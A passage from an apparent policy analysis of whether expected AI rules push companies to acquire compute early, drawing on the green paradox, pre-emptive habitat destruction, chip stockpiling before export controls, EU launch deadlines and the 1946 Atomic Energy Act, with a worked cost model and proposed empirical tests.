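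Congress may get some of the missing records sooner. From January, Democratic committee leaders can subpoena the August framework, the letters to Anthropic, the test results behind them and messages between officials and Nvidia's directors. The White House could withhold some of these by claiming executive privilege, but Nvidia would find it harder to refuse a subpoena.

A law such as the FRONTIER Act could replace improvised orders with a defined emergency power. But unless Congress also limits the use of export controls against hosted models, a president who dislikes the new procedure could go back to those controls.

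To test for favouritism, investigators could list every model the government reviewed, how long it waited and how dangerous the tests showed it to be. Suppose they compared six models from developers on good terms with the White House and six from developers on bad terms, all with similar test results. If waiting times had nothing to do with politics, the chance that the six longest waits would all belong to the second group is:

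1 ÷ 924 ≈ 0.1%

With only one model from each group, there is a 50% chance that the disfavoured developer's model waited longer. The public record so far covers one withdrawn release and one delayed launch, and the government has not published test results for either.

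## Whether the wait for rules speeds up acquisition

A company that expects a rule next year may buy this year what the rule would forbid. Economists who have studied this kind of rush among oil producers and forest owners find that an expected rule can speed up acquisition, leave it unchanged or slow it down, depending mostly on how the rule treats people who acted early.

### Oil wells and woodpeckers

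The best-known example of expected rules speeding up the activity they target is the "green paradox", named by the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn. An oilfield owner who expects climate policy to shrink the market has a reason to sell oil sooner, so a policy meant to cut emissions can raise them for a while.

Sinn (2015) explains in *The Green Paradox* that the effect depends on how the policy's cost to the owner changes over time. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a policy lowers the price of oil by $10 a barrel this year. If the owner expects to lose $10.50 a barrel next year, the two losses are worth the same today and the owner has no reason to change plans. The owner has a reason to sell sooner if next year's expected loss is $15, and to wait if it is $8.

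Sinn believes this explains why fuel prices did not rise after the 1980s, but many other things affect fuel prices. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, found better evidence in the prediction-market odds of an American climate bill passing in 2009 and 2010. When the odds rose, oil futures prices fell, as they should if traders expected oil owners to sell more. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4%.

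Forest owners are a closer comparison for AI companies, because they too can act before a rule applies to them. The US Endangered Species Act restricts logging on land where the red-cockaded woodpecker lives. The bird nests in old pines, so an owner who cuts the trees young can make sure it never moves in. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, work out that an owner should cut early if:

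chance that the birds arrive × chance that officials find them × loss from the restrictions > cost of cutting early

For example, with a 40% chance of arrival, a 50% chance of detection and a loss of $100,000, an owner would cut early if that cost less than $20,000.

Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina, 385 of which were cut between 1984 and 1990. Owners with more woodpecker colonies within 10 or 15 miles were more likely to cut, and they cut younger trees. Lueck and Michael accounted for the trees' age, species and value. The result for colonies within 5 miles was in the same direction but not statistically significant, perhaps because some of those owners already faced restrictions.

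Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near the birds tended to cut early. But Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (1998) found this effect only among forestry companies, not among other private owners. A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in the 1990s. By then, the government had proposed halving the area that owners had to protect for each colony. From 1995, it also promised owners that they would face no further restrictions if they protected the birds they already had. These changes may explain why early cutting declined.

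### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. A company wants 100 units of compute by the end of two years. Building *x* units in a year costs *x*²/100, so each extra unit costs more than the last, as it would if the company had to outbid others for chips and electricians. With probability *q*, a rule bars all building in the second year, and each missing unit then costs the company 1.5. If it builds *x* units in the first year, its expected cost is:

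*x*²/100 + (1 − *q*)(100 − *x*)²/100 + 1.5*q*(100 − *x*)

The first term is the cost of building in year one. The second is the cost of building the rest in year two if no rule arrives, and the third is the loss if one does. The cost is lowest when:

*x* = (100 − 25*q*) ÷ (2 − *q*)

If there is no risk of a rule, the company builds 50 units each year. If the chance of a rule is 50%, it builds 58.3 units in the first year, or 17% more.

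The rush to acquire before the rule takes effect weakens the rule but does not cancel it. The company, which wanted 100 units, would be left with 50 if the rule took it by surprise, 58.3 if it had thought the rule 50% likely, and 75 if it had been certain the rule was coming.

All this assumes that the company can keep using whatever it built in time. Suppose instead that the rule also limits existing compute, so that the company can use only a fraction *s* of its first-year units. The best first-year amount becomes:

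*x* = (100(1 − *q*) + 75*qs*) ÷ (2 − *q*)

| Chance of the rule | First-year building if the company keeps all its units | If it keeps half | If it keeps none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 53.6 | 48.2 | 42.9 |
| 50% | 58.3 | 45.8 | 33.3 |
| 75% | 65 | 42.5 | 20 |
| 100% | 75 | 37.5 | 0 |

On these numbers, the possibility of a rule encourages building early if *s* is above two-thirds and discourages it if *s* is below, however likely the rule is. Starting from 50 units, building one more unit costs about 1 in either year. If the rule comes, the unit built early saves 1.5 × *s*, which is more than 1 only if *s* is above two-thirds.

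#### Who gets an exemption

Grandfathering produces the table's second column. Legislators have good reasons for it, since companies invested under the old law and would fight a bill that made those investments worthless. But exempting everything a company owns on the day a law takes effect rewards companies that rush to acquire more before then. Legislators can remove most of that reward by exempting only what a company owned when they introduced the bill.

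A government can also impose a rule without warning. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, with immediate effect. That prevents a last-minute rush, though buyers who have seen it happen may stockpile earlier next time.

MIRI's draft treaty would apply to chips that people already own, so its supporters can expect a smaller rush to acquire chips before it takes effect than a ban on new chips would cause. The treaty would instead give owners a reason to hide their chips.

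### Chips before export controls

Export controls usually apply to future shipments, not to chips already delivered, so buyers who expect controls should rush to order. There is some evidence that this happens. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared new American controls. Washington restricted the main chip they had ordered, the A800, that October. A year later Reuters reported that Huawei and Baidu were stockpiling advanced memory chips from Samsung, and the United States restricted those in December 2024.

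Both reports relied on people who knew the buyers' plans, so they are better evidence of why companies bought chips than sales figures alone. Early in 2025, for instance, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in three months, just before the letter to Nvidia. They may have expected the restriction, but Reuters attributed much of the demand to companies that wanted to run DeepSeek's models, which had become extremely popular that January.

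Sales by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print chips, are even harder to interpret. China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when new Dutch licensing rules took effect. ASML said it was mostly delivering machines that Chinese customers had ordered in 2022 or earlier, because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Fear of controls might still have prompted those orders.

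Some early purchases look farsighted only in hindsight. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips running in 2021, a year before the United States restricted them. The fund used AI for trading, so it had an ordinary reason to buy them.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips could lead Chinese developers to rush to train models rather than to buy chips. Buying chips early achieves little because the rule also covers chips already abroad. A developer that expects to lose its rented chips in February can still keep the weights it has trained, so it has a reason to train as much as it can before then.

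### Releases before the European deadline

The EU gave developers extra time to comply for models on its market before 2 August 2025, which was a reason to launch in July. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late to qualify. OpenAI could probably have launched a week earlier if the extra time had mattered much to it.

The exemption was probably worth little to OpenAI. By signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, it had already agreed to follow most of the same requirements, and the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. The exemption would be worth more to a developer that couldn't document its training data, but two launches are too few to show whether such developers hurried.

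Uncertainty about European rules has also delayed releases. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-processing models from the EU because it found regulators there too unpredictable.

### Other reasons to hurry

Demand, rivalry and easy funding could all produce the same fast purchases even if companies expected no new rules. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI companies are trying to capture the value of entire industries and are in a hurry to gain wealth and political influence. They don't claim that the companies are trying to beat new rules, and they suggest that data-centre construction could be "a momentary spike" if people move to smaller models on their own devices. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published the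 same summer, they blame market incentives for the constant retraining of models at the largest possible scale.

Developers have good financial reason to hurry. They recover much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up, as the policy writer Dean Ball points out in a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June. Delay is expensive for data centres too. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* cites an estimate by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that a nine-month delay hurts a data centre's finances nearly as much as doubling its lifetime electricity bill.

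Ball also explains why some expected rules would slow construction. Investors in data centres assume that American companies can sell AI services to almost the whole world. If they expected the government to let only a hundred or so companies use the best models, they would have much less reason to build. This resembles the case in the last column of the table, where early building is worthless once the rule arrives.

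The effect of rivalry between countries is harder to separate from the effect of expected rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI is a race and "therefore speed wins". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this kind of thinking leads each country to weaken its own rules. If so, rivalry causes both the fast purchases and the missing laws, which would appear together even if neither caused the other.

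Financing also affects how fast companies buy chips. A company that can raise $10 billion cheaply today may buy them before investors change their minds. But money can also slow companies down. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's heavy spending, not safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown.

#### Rules that could stop construction

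The main bills in Congress give American companies little reason to stockpile chips, since a bill like the FRONTIER Act wouldn't limit how many they may own. Local and state decisions on data centres are closer to the worked example. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects. New York paused data-centre permits in the summer, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). A developer in a neighbouring state might now apply early, in case that state's legislature does the same.

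Companies may not be able to speed up acquisition much even if they want to. The average American wait for a grid connection is two years, according to The Economist's article. A company that starts a site today because it fears a law in 2027 will probably finish too late, though it could still rent capacity or sign contracts that a later law might exempt.

Export controls have probably led Chinese buyers to stockpile some chips. For American developers, the ordinary reasons to hurry seem strong enough to explain the boom in buying, and nobody has yet shown that expected rules add much to it.

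### Atomic energy, 1945–1947

A legislature can later try to reassign assets that holders acquired early, whatever their reason for doing so. The United States did this with atomic energy. When the Second World War ended, the Army controlled the reactors at Hanford, the uranium-enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, the laboratory at Los Alamos and the bombs. General Leslie Groves had run the Army's bomb project in secret, and no statute said who should control atomic energy in peacetime.

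Groves had also been collecting the raw material. In June 1944, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, a secret organisation chaired by Groves, to buy uranium and thorium abroad. Its main source was a mine in the Belgian Congo, and Belgium gave the two countries first refusal on the ore. The trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide, partly through a special account outside the usual government audits. In December 1945, Groves claimed that the partners controlled about 97% of the world's uranium output.

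Rivalry explains Groves's ore purchases better than a rush to buy before rules applied. He started buying while Germany was still fighting, and he also wanted to keep the ore from the Soviet Union.

Congress considered two bills. The first, in October 1945, would have let military officers keep a large role, and many of the Manhattan Project's scientists campaigned against it. The second became the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. It created a commission of five civilians, who took over from the Army at midnight on 31 December, less than 17 months after Hiroshima. The project then had about 44,000 workers, most of them employed by contractors.

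The Act made the commission the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) under American jurisdiction, including material that already existed, and promised to compensate any private owner. A company that had stockpiled plutonium in 1945 would have gained only that compensation.

So a late law can reassign assets, but this transfer was easy because the Army already held the plants for the government, and contractors such as Union Carbide ran them without owning them. Truman could therefore transfer most of the project by executive order. Even so, the commission found in early 1947 that none of the bombs was assembled and that many of the people who knew how to assemble them had left.

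The secret uranium arrangement continued after the Act was passed. In January 1948, Britain agreed that the United States could have all the Congo's ore for the next two years.

#### The Baruch Plan

The attempt to put these assets under international control failed. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, including uranium mining, and countries would lose their veto over punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

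The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan then stalled in the Security Council. Neither side had waited for the result. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote.

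#### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that weights can be copied. The Army no longer had its plutonium once the commission took it over, but a developer or a thief could still have a copy of weights that a new agency took over. The closest equivalent in 1946 was information about how to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and no American law could undo that.

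Even with that help, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, because it also had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone with a copy of a trillion-parameter model could run it on a single eight-chip server. Compute is more like the plants at Oak Ridge, which were large, expensive and impossible to copy. A law passed late could therefore transfer a data centre much more reliably than a model.

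Private ownership is another difference, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The wartime atomic project cost about $2 billion, or some $30 billion in today's money, whereas investors recently valued OpenAI alone at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's shareholders and lenders would also have far more reason to sue than the Army's contractors did.

### Data that would show a rush

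A chart of rising chip sales wouldn't be enough. Sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the rush in the worked example adds only 17% to one year's building. Researchers would need to look for the different patterns that each motive should produce:

| Reason to buy | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Expected rule | Purchases rise before a known date, mainly among buyers the rule would bind, and fall afterwards |
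| Demand | Purchases follow the number of users and the price of renting chips |
| Rivalry | Purchases follow a competitor's announcements |
| Cheap capital | Purchases follow share prices and borrowing costs |

A fall in purchases after the rule takes effect would suggest that buyers had only moved purchases forward, since they would then need to buy less later. The rule itself could also cause the fall by preventing further purchases, so the evidence would be stronger if sales of related equipment that the rule doesn't cover, such as cooling systems, rose and fell at the same time.

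Lueck and Michael could identify a rush because only some owners were near woodpeckers. Researchers could do the same for AI by comparing companies that a rule would bind with similar companies just outside its scope. Suppose the first group raised its orders by 60% in the six months before the rule, and the second by 40%. The difference of 20 percentage points would be a first estimate of the rush, if the two groups' orders had grown at the same rate before anyone expected the rule.

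Norman and Schlenker's method could work too. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) want Democrats to be ready to pass AI laws when the new Congress meets in January. If companies fear limits on construction, chips for immediate delivery should become more expensive relative to chips for delivery in 2028 whenever such a law becomes more likely. A general rise in demand would be more likely to raise both prices.

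Internal company records would be the most direct evidence. A board paper that recommended signing a lease by December because a permit rule might start in January would show the motive in one case. Investigators should also ask for the company's construction plans from before the rule was in the news, because if it had always planned to sign in December, the rule didn't speed it up.
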